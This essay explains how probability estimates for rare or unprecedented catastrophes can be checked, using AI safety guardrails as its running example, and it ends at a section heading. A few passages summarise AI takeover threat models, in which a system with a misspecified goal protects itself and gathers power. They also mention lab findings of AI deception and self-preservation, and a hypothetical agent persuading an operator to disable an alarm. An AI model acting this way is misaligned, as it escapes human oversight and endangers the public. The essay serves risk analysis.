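# Checking Probability Estimates for Rare, Catastrophic and Unprecedented Events

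## What it means to check a probability for an event that has not happened

Estimates of the probability of catastrophes guide decisions about nuclear reactors, aircraft, dams, bank reserves and, more recently, artificial intelligence. These probabilities are often one in a million or smaller, and they are much harder to check than ordinary forecasts. Anyone can compare a year of rain forecasts with a year of weather, but for an accident that has never happened there are no cases to count, and for one that happens once in a generation there are too few to test an estimate well. Engineers, statisticians, bank regulators and professional forecasters have developed other ways to test these estimates, each with its own limits.

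One proposed safety measure for AI systems is a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action would cause catastrophic harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose an AI system proposes to install new software on the computers that control a city's water supply. The guardrail should allow this only if the probability of catastrophic harm is below one in a million. No such installation has ever caused a catastrophe, so nobody can look up how often it happens. The guardrail will still produce a number, and the people who rely on it need some way to find out whether that number is right.

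### How the guardrail works

The guardrail is built around a world model, a learned system that assigns probabilities to what will happen, including the results of an action. The designers add a definition of harm and a harm threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which the guardrail blocks the action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The system works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above the threshold. The paper calls the underlying design Scientist AI because it is trained to explain and predict the world, not to reach goals in it. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is still developing the system. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s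 LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports 300 million Canadian dollars in new backing from the two governments.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether a certain recipe would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the recipe's chance of working at 55%, and the chance that releasing this answer would cause a designated harm at 30%. The system withholds the answer, which is an easy decision because 30% is far above any threshold a designer would choose for a deadly toxin. The hard case is an action that the world model gives a one in five million chance of causing harm when the true chance is one in fifty thousand. The guardrail allows the action, and most likely no harm occurs that would reveal the error.

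In the most recent formal version of the design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases its output with the probability if it abstains. It blocks the output when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, rather than using an absolute cutoff such as one in a million. (The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) An action that raises the probability of harm from one in ten million to one in a million raises the log-odds by about 2.3. An action that raises it from 1% to 1.0001% adds roughly the same absolute risk but raises the log-odds by only 0.0001. The one-in-a-million rule is easier to reason about, but both rules depend on tiny probabilities that someone has to check.

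### Two meanings of "one in a million"

Probability can mean a long-run frequency. In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, Hájek describes and rejects a version of this view in which the probability of an attribute in a class of cases is the limit that its relative frequency would approach if the sequence of cases were infinite. On this reading, one in a million means that one installation in a million would end in catastrophe if agents installed such software on such water systems forever, which will never happen.

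Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is usually measured through betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. Your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a million dollars if it happens, ignoring that the millionth dollar is worth less to most people than the first. This method has trouble with small probabilities and with disasters. If the prize can be divided into only 100 parts, the bets cannot distinguish an impossible event from eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.4%. A bet on a disaster may also be impossible to collect, like the one a man in Britain placed during the solar eclipse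 of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they place the bet.

Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability, since otherwise an opponent can sell the believer a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But this is a weak requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person could assign probability 0.999 to the claim that a sentence rules the universe without breaking any of those laws. Degrees of belief also have to depend on facts about the world. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using frequencies. He held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

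The guardrail's number is a degree of belief in this sense, although a machine computes it. It estimates how probable harm is given the training data, so the natural way to check it is Ramsey's method of comparing it with a frequency.

### Calibration and the reference class

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. The table shows an invented record of a world model's predictions. The upper rows cover ordinary problems, such as an installation needing a restart, and the bottom row covers catastrophic harm.

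| Stated probability | Number of predictions | Events expected | Events observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 128 | 64% |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 205 | 41% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 102 | 10.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

The model is well calibrated at 10% and 40%. At 80% it is overconfident, and a user could correct for that by treating an 80% forecast as roughly 64%. The zero in the bottom row is consistent with the model's forecast but is almost no evidence for it, because the record would most likely still show zero if the true probability were ten times higher.

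Many systems output a number between 0 and 1 that has never passed even this test. *Look Before You Restore* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair damaged images, includes a predictor of the harm that each repair step might do. The predictor was not recalibrated, so the paper warns that a predicted 0.2 "should not be read as a 20% harm rate". Another option is to leave the scores as they are and use data to choose a threshold for acting. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate a mobile phone's screen. The agent acts only if a risk score is at or below a threshold chosen to limit how many harmful actions get through. The image study tried something similar as a side analysis, with 215 to 229 recorded steps in each of five rounds and a target harm rate of 25%. In one round, no threshold qualified. Both approaches need recorded examples of harm, and there are none for catastrophes.

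Calibration also depends on how one groups the predictions. Suppose half of the 1,000 predictions at 10% concerned office computers, where 12 problems occurred, and half concerned industrial machinery, where 90 did. The observed rate is 10.2% overall, but 2.4% for the computers and 18% for the machinery. An operator of industrial machinery who trusted the 10% would underestimate the risk by almost half.

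Every frequency is counted within some group of cases, called a reference class, and there is often no obvious choice of class. The installation at the waterworks belongs to the class of all actions that AI agents have ever taken, nearly all of them harmless. It also belongs to the class of software changes to industrial control systems, some of which have caused outages, and to the class of installations by an AI agent at this particular plant, which has one member. The broad classes have plenty of data about cases that differ from this one, while the narrow classes fit the case but have almost no data. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism.

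Even if the world model did well on every row of the table except the last, that would not justify trusting its one-in-a-million estimates. Its estimates for common events draw on thousands of similar cases, while its tiny ones depend on what it does far from most of its data, where a system that predicts common events well can still do badly. An error of a tenth of a percentage point makes no practical difference to a forecast of 40%, but at one in a million it means that the true risk could be a thousand times the harm threshold. An average over all predictions will not show an error like that. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that average calibration is not enough and that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory failing when an experiment reaches conditions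 nobody had tested. Calibration also does not require a forecast to be useful. If one action in a million is catastrophic, a guardrail that assigns a probability of one in a million to every action is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous action from a safe one.

### Air crashes, asteroids and AI takeover

How well a probability can be checked without a good calibration record depends on the kind of event. Fatal airline crashes are rare, but they have happened often enough to count. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and a handful end in a fatal crash. The reference class is open to argument, for instance whether the record of older aircraft applies to a new type, but an estimate for airline flights in general can be checked against the observed frequency.

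The destruction of a city by an asteroid would be an unprecedented event, with no confirmed case, but the mechanism is well understood. In 1908 an object from space exploded over the Tunguska region of Siberia and flattened a large area of forest, and it could have exploded over a city instead. To estimate the probability, one multiplies the rate at which objects of that size arrive by the share of the Earth's surface that cities cover. If, for simple arithmetic, we assume that one object arrives every thousand years and cities cover a thousandth of the surface, the probability is one in a million per year. Nobody can check this estimate against a record of destroyed cities, but people can check each factor separately. Astronomers can count asteroids and date craters, and maps show how much ground cities cover.

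A takeover by an AI system is also unprecedented, and people dispute the mechanism. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe several routes. Developers might specify a goal loosely, or a system might learn a goal that differs from the intended one without showing the difference until after release. In either case, the system might then protect itself and gather power, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They say the likelihood of such events is very hard to determine, and cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligent AI above 10%. Laboratory findings of deception and self-preservation in current systems are evidence about some of these steps, but they don't settle whether the whole sequence would happen. Researchers who disagree about AI takeover may not agree on which steps belong in the calculation, whereas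 astronomers who disagree about the asteroid estimate can count more asteroids.

The 2025 proposal invokes the precautionary principle (the rule that one should proceed with great caution when a severe risk has an unknown likelihood), which is in some tension with its proposed device for comparing a likelihood with a threshold. The two can be consistent, since the probability that one action does harm may be much easier to estimate than the probability that AI development as a whole ends in disaster. That seems right for the toxin recipe. It is doubtful for an action that would cause harm through a takeover, because the estimate for that action depends on the same disputed steps.

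Restricting the guardrail to well-understood dangers would not avoid this, because the probability of catastrophic harm covers every route to it. Suppose the familiar routes at the installation have a combined probability of two in ten million, below the threshold of one in a million. Suppose a disputed route has a probability of zero on one view and one in ten thousand on another. The total is then either well under the threshold or about a hundred times over it, and the careful work on the familiar routes makes no difference to the decision. The problem is worst when the route is a novel mechanism, one that produced none of the data behind the estimate.

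### Three questions about one number

When people ask whether an estimate is right, they may be asking whether the calculation is correct given the model, whether the model describes the world accurately, or whether the estimate is good enough for the decision. People often confuse these questions, and evidence that answers one often does not answer the others.

The calculation is a single multiplication for the asteroid but a serious problem for a world model. The number the guardrail is meant to report comes from the posterior, the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner gives to theories after taking the data into account. Computing it exactly would usually take too much computing power, so a neural network approximates it. Researchers can test the approximation on cases where they know the true probability because they built the case or computed it exhaustively, and they can use simulation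 to recompute small probabilities that a model implies. Passing these tests shows that the arithmetic is sound, but the model may still have left out a hazard.

Evidence on whether the model is right about the world comes from accident records, comparisons of past forecasts with outcomes, and near misses. Bengio and colleagues (2026) state that their safety guarantee holds relative to the posterior, not the true probabilities, and that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to assess the relevant hazards. A guardrail could therefore reproduce its posterior perfectly and still allow a catastrophic action because nothing in the data pointed to the danger. Expert judgment can sometimes help where records are insufficient, though some writers think that no data could determine certain probabilities.

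How accurate a probability estimate needs to be depends on how it will be used. Suppose a guardrail allows an action only if the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million. If the estimate is one in a billion, it is right to allow the action even if the estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, because the true probability would still be only one in ten million. If the estimate is one in two million, it would be wrong to allow the action if the estimate were too low by a factor of three.

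The total risk also depends on the number of actions. If agents take a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. This is why the 2026 design has a separate limit for the whole period of use, and why Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a larger effect. They also assume that withholding an output is the cautious option, and say that the threshold needs separate analysis where it is not. That could easily be the case at the waterworks. If the new software repairs a fault in chlorine dosing, blocking the installation has its own probability of harm, which someone also has to estimate and check.

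## What a record without the event can show

In the invented table above, 10,000 clean predictions were almost no evidence about a rate of one in a million. A short calculation shows how many would be enough. Suppose the trials, such as software installations, are independent and each has the same probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. The probability that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So if the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record of *n* trials would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the shortcut the rule of three.

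A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without the event. A thousand waterworks, each installing one piece of software a week, would need about 58 years to complete that many.

Shorter records miss dangerous systems. The table gives the probability that a record is clean for three true rates.

| True rate of catastrophe | Clean after 300,000 trials | Clean after 3,000,000 trials |
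|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 97% | 74% |

A record of 300,000 trials without the event is fairly good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. But it has little statistical power to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in ten million, because the event would probably not have occurred at either rate. Bank supervisors face a milder form of this problem when they count the days on which losses exceed a model's forecast, since they usually have a few such days to count.

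Requiring three million clean trials can also reject a system that meets the target. A system with a true rate of one in three million is three times safer than the target, yet it would fail the test about 63% of the time, and each failed test would mean a real catastrophe.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a test of one copy would take more than a million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten.

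Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to examine whether developers could reach the target faster by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

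They found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input. It would need about 1.3 years of testing. A guardrail could resemble such a system, since it might judge only a few actions a day, each of them quickly. But testers also have to know the right answer for every input, and they don't for a guardrail's smallest estimates.

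Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. In their model, if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will last as long again as it already has. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

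The target itself is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

A good development method does not provide the missing evidence either. If a method has met its target in all *n* earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success in the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%, and the calculation assumes that someone could tell whether the first ten systems had met a target of one in a billion.

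### Self-driving cars and prior belief

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. Other claims, such as that they are safer than human drivers by a given amount, require more miles, sometimes hundreds of billions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries to drive these distances, so test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

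Their calculation uses only the miles driven. In practice, companies have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much a clean record adds to that confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. When the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that prior, which is mostly guesswork. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief from engineers. They might be 90% confident, for example, that the car's fatality rate is no higher than some goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the least reassuring conclusion.

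For a clean record, the worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the rate *p* that the engineers want to rule out, where the car is unacceptable but the danger is hardest to notice. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car's rate is no higher than *p* is at least

0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

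Suppose the goal is a hundredth of the human fatality rate and *p* is the human rate. After 69 million miles, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.99 and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about 0.47, so the result is 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. This takes a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, but confidence was already 90% at the start, and the 69 million miles only halved the doubt from 10% to 5%. If engineers begin with 10% confidence in the goal, they need 476 million miles, more than under the rule of three.

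The same formula applies to the guardrail's threshold of one in a million. A person who is already 90% sure that the rate of catastrophe is at most one in 100 million would need about 750,000 actions without a catastrophe to become 95% sure that the rate is below the threshold.

With only this partial belief, no number of clean miles can justify claiming a rate below ε, because the belief allows a rate of exactly ε and clean miles cannot rule that out. Deaths greatly increase the mileage required. If the car has been involved in 43 deaths and its maker wants to show a rate 20% below that of human drivers, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles. The conservative calculation requires about 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence.

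The conclusion then depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a part by conventional methods but cannot yet prove a machine learning system correct. That option is not available for the guardrail described earlier, because the guardrail is supposed to be the safety subsystem and is itself a learned model. Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives an example in which the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. If the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the developers can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe that the system meets the goal before they begin testing.

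### Kinds of event that have not yet occurred

A record that lacks a particular event may still contain many other rare ones. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing used this fact while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Their formula estimates the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared. The estimate is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

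If we remove each observation from the record in turn, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once. The share of observations that are the only ones of their kind therefore estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a log of AI agents' mishaps contains 100,000 entries and 40 are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next mishap will be of a new kind is about 0.04%. An operator could use this figure to judge how well the log covers what can go wrong. But it doesn't measure how harmful the new kinds would be, and it depends on how finely the mishaps are sorted into kinds.

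The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), include a talk on such methods by Alon Orlitsky, an electrical engineer at the University of California, San Diego. He and his students used the formula and a database of more than 50,000 events in some 12,000 cities to predict terrorist incidents in cities that had seen few or none the year before. Orlitsky reported that the predictions tracked the actual numbers well. David Aldous, one of the workshop's planners, objected that such methods treat the data as having no structure, although the cities where attacks happen do have structure.

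The formula does not work for a single yes-or-no event. In a record of *n* years without a nuclear war, the only kind of outcome is "no war", which has occurred *n* times. No kind has occurred exactly once, so the formula gives an estimate of zero for unseen kinds, whatever the true risk. Orlitsky argued that predicting such an event is impossible. He pointed to a published exchange between the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, who could agree only that the risk of nuclear war was too high. Their disagreement is weak support for so strong a claim, and the asteroid estimate in the previous section shows that people can sometimes reach a probability by counting other things, such as craters. But he is right that the years without a war do not determine the probability by themselves, since they give only an upper bound.

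### Records that only survivors can keep

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of events that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. In their example, a huge eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each million-year period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period therefore has a 5% chance of containing an eruption that humanity survives and a 50% chance of containing no eruption. Among the periods that humanity survives, only 5 in 55, or one in eleven, contain an eruption, so the survivors' history would show eruptions at less than a fifth of the true rate.

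Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but says it leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose survivors look back on eleven periods and find one eruption, and they want to know whether the probability of an eruption is one in two per period or one in eleven. Among civilisations that have survived, such a history is about 3.9 times as probable under the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable under the lower rate. Taken together, these favour the lower rate by a factor of about 72. An observer watching from Mars would get the same result, because the chance of surviving an eruption cancels out of the calculation. The observed frequency therefore remains a fair guide to the eruption rate.

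Survivorship misleads when someone picks the sample because it survived. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them ever had a fatal heart attack, which is no evidence that the diet is healthy. The same finding would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen these people when they were young. A company makes the same mistake with AI agents if it collects logs only from the sites that are still running.

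A small effect may remain under some theories of how people should reason about their own existence. In the discussion under a forum post of the same title by Rose (2024), Lukas Finnveden considered two planets that both face either a high risk or a low one. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone who exists. An observer who has survived the first period then ends up with a probability of 38.5% for the high risk. A rival principle gives 35.7%. Finnveden doubts that any sizeable effect is real. Thomas's argument seems convincing, and it means that the rule of three also works for extinction. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of extinction is about one in 67,000 per year. This bound covers only natural causes, since humans have had the means to destroy themselves for less than a century.

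### Whether the next trial resembles the last

Each of these methods assumes that future trials will be like past ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, one of the researchers behind the conservative Bayesian study described the ideal condition as "invariance of everything". The researcher still thought the calculation useful, because claims that fail even under that condition are clearly overoptimistic.

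Zhao and colleagues worked out what happens when the condition fails. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles in one city and its maker wants to use it in another. If the engineers are certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing there. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. The same figures apply when the maker replaces the car's software and hopes the new version is no worse. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the first city make it harder to show that the car is safe in the second, because they make it more likely that the car is exceptionally safe in the first city and much less safe in the second.

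One response is to extend use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for doing this with vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, the record so far supports a claim about the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. This claim is weaker than a bound on the long-run rate and easier to support. Staged deployment also limits how many people an undetected fault can harm, although keeping the number of vehicles small gives less protection against a catastrophe that could occur on a single use.

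Trials can also be too similar to one another. An agent that installs the same software a thousand times on identical computers has run something closer to one test than a thousand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this situation. They separate the probability that a run fails from the probability that it fails when the previous run did, and they let an assessor state their confidence that the runs depend on each other.

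The conditions for AI agents change often because developers replace the models, give them new tools and connect them to new systems. An attacker can also search for cases that the record does not include. Suppose agents have completed three million installations without a catastrophe, and a new version is the first that can persuade a plant operator to switch off an alarm. The old record contains no trials of that route to harm, so *n* is zero and the rule of three gives no bound.

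## Scoring rules and calibration tests for very small probabilities

When an event has happened at least a few times, the record can help show which of two forecasters gave it the better probability. Statisticians compare forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. The most common proper rules for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *f*, the Brier penalty is (1 − *f*)² when the event happens and *f*² when it does not. The log penalty is −ln *f* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) when it does not.

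### A thousand times too low

Suppose an accident has a true probability of one in 1,000 per trial, and a forecaster says one in a million. Compared with giving the true probability, this forecast adds an average of (0.001 − 0.000001)², or about 0.000001, to the Brier penalty per trial and about 0.006 to the log penalty. If the true probability is one in a million and the forecaster says one in 1,000, the added Brier penalty is the same and the added log penalty is about 0.001.

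The excess Brier penalty depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability, so forecasting zero for a hazard with a true probability of 0.1% gets the same penalty as forecasting 0.1% for a hazard that doesn't exist. The expected excess is only 0.000001 in both cases. Forecasting 40% when the true probability is 41% gives an excess of 0.0001, which is a hundred times larger.

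The log score separates the forecasters more clearly, but almost entirely because of the rare trial in which the accident happens. In that trial, the bad forecaster, who said one in a million, gets a penalty of 13.8 and the rival gets 6.9. In every other trial, the bad forecaster's penalty is about 0.001 smaller than the rival's. Over 1,000 trials with one accident, the bad forecaster gains about 1 on the rival in the quiet trials and loses 6.9 in the trial with the accident. The bad forecaster is ahead until the accident happens, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trials will pass without one.

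Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, use a probability of one in 1,000 because it is close to an estimate of the chance of a shock above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. They show that the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. It also ranks a forecast a thousand times too low above one four times too high, while the log score reverses that order. *The problem with the Brier score* gives similar examples and concludes that the score encourages forecasts of zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

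Even the log score needs many events to tell small probabilities apart. Serafini and colleagues calculated how often 10,000 trials would distinguish a true forecast of one in 1,000 from a forecast a third as large. The log score would clearly favour the true forecast 30% of the time, and the Brier score 21%. Nearly all the other results would be inconclusive.

The log penalty is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of zero, so people who use the score often cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that the capped score is no longer proper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If the penalty stops growing once the stated probability falls below 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability below about 0.27% does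 best by saying zero.

Seismologists have also used an improper score, in which forecasters bet their probabilities against each other. When each forecaster bets separately against a reference forecast that is too high, one who gives too low a probability makes a small gain in every trial without an event. Serafini and colleagues set the reference at five times the true probability and again compared the true forecast with one a third as large. In 10,000 trials, this score would favour the wrong forecast 33% of the time and the true one almost never.

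### Errors that disappear in a group

As with the office computers and industrial machinery earlier, errors within one group of forecasts, or bin, can cancel out. When the stated probabilities are very small, much larger errors can stay hidden. Suppose a bin holds a million predictions of one in 10,000, so the expected number of events is 100. For 1,000 of these predictions, the true probability is 1%, a hundred times higher than stated, and the rest are correct. The true expected number is then about 110. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 10 in either direction, so the bin will usually pass a calibration test. If the other 999,000 predictions are instead about 10% too high, just enough to cancel the first error, the true expected number is 100 and no amount of data in this bin will reveal the errors.

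Putting those 1,000 predictions in their own bin would make the error obvious, because the bin would contain about ten events where the forecasts imply 0.1. But the tester has to know which feature sets them apart, such as the type of machine on which an AI agent installs software, and has to choose it before looking at the outcomes. If the tester tries enough features, some group will look miscalibrated by chance.

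### Judging forecasts after a disaster

In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case as an example of the common practice of examining forecasts only after an extreme event has happened. Under this practice, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict disaster.

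In one simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes depends partly on a signal and partly on chance, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster sees the signal and uses it perfectly. Another, the extremist, sees the same signal but always adds 2.5 to the prediction. Over all the cases, the average error is 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error is lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

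The same thing happened with real forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When Lerch and colleagues scored four forecasting models only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed worse at predicting inflation in the current quarter than a year ahead.

The problem comes from sorting cases by what happened. If it rains on 10 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 10%, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet looking only at those 10 days makes the forecaster seem to have missed the rain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting by outcome biases the evaluation even of calibrated forecasts. Sorting by forecast, as in a calibration table, avoids this bias. An operator who reviewed a guardrail only after accidents would make the same mistake, since a guardrail that blocked every action would have a perfect record.

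Threshold-weighted scores are one remedy. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for every possible amount of rainfall tomorrow. The ordinary score adds up the Brier penalties for all questions like "will at most *z* millimetres fall?" The weighted version counts only the questions about levels above a chosen threshold, such as 15 millimetres, but counts them every day, including dry days. A forecaster who always predicts a deluge is therefore penalized whenever there is none. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this restored the correct ranking, with an average penalty of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

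By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the data, which amounts to comparing their unweighted log scores. Lerch and colleagues found that weighting the score towards extremes usually added little power. Weighting can also mislead when no observation exceeds the chosen level, because the penalty then depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above that level, and the forecaster who put the least there scores best. In one test, they drew 100 observations at a time from a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that very large values were fairly common. As they raised the level, two of the three weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast with a thin tail over one that was closer to the truth.

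### Calibration in the tail

No choice of proper score completely solves this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that for any proper score there is a forecast with the wrong tail whose average penalty is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Roughly, the forecast's errors can be confined to values so extreme that they hardly ever affect the average. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to several scores used together and proposed checking the tail directly.

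Their check has two parts, occurrence and severity. Occurrence compares how often outcomes exceed a high level with the forecast frequency. If 1,000 forecasts each put the chance of more than 15 millimetres of rain at 2%, the expected number of such days is 20. If there are 30, the occurrence ratio is 1.5 and the forecast probabilities were too low.

Severity is how far an outcome exceeds the level, when it does. Suppose a forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 15 millimetres of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 25, and 25 millimetres fell. According to the forecast, three quarters of days above 15 millimetres should have less rain than this, so the day's severity value is 0.75. If the forecasts are right, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity values approach an even spread as the level rises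 towards the highest possible outcome.

The diagnostic plot combines the two parts. For each number *u* between 0 and 1, it shows the number of days above the level whose severity value is at most *u*, divided by the number of days above the level that the forecasts implied. The curve should follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its height at *u* = 1 is the occurrence ratio, and a bend points to an error in the forecast severity.

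Allen and colleagues tried the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts, which came from 51 runs of a weather model, did badly, especially for heavy rain. The researchers then compared two statistical corrections, one using a logistic distribution, which has a thin tail, and the other using a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier one. Both made the forecasts much more reliable overall, and the logistic version had an average penalty about 1% lower. But its tail was far too thin, which the usual checks would not have revealed.

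The extreme value version did much better in the tail, though not perfectly. In tests of severity, its *p*-values (the probability of a discrepancy at least this large if the forecasts were right) were 0.00 at 5 millimetres, 0.01 at 10 and 0.83 at 15. In tests of occurrence, they were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 at the same amounts. The tests treat all cases as independent, but neighbouring stations often get the same storm, so these values probably overstate the evidence against the forecasts.

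The highest level in the study, 15 millimetres, is about the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall, and roughly 400 cases exceed it. But tail calibration is defined by a limit that no finite record reaches, so a forecast that is well calibrated at 15 millimetres could still be wrong at 150.

### Scoring against a known probability

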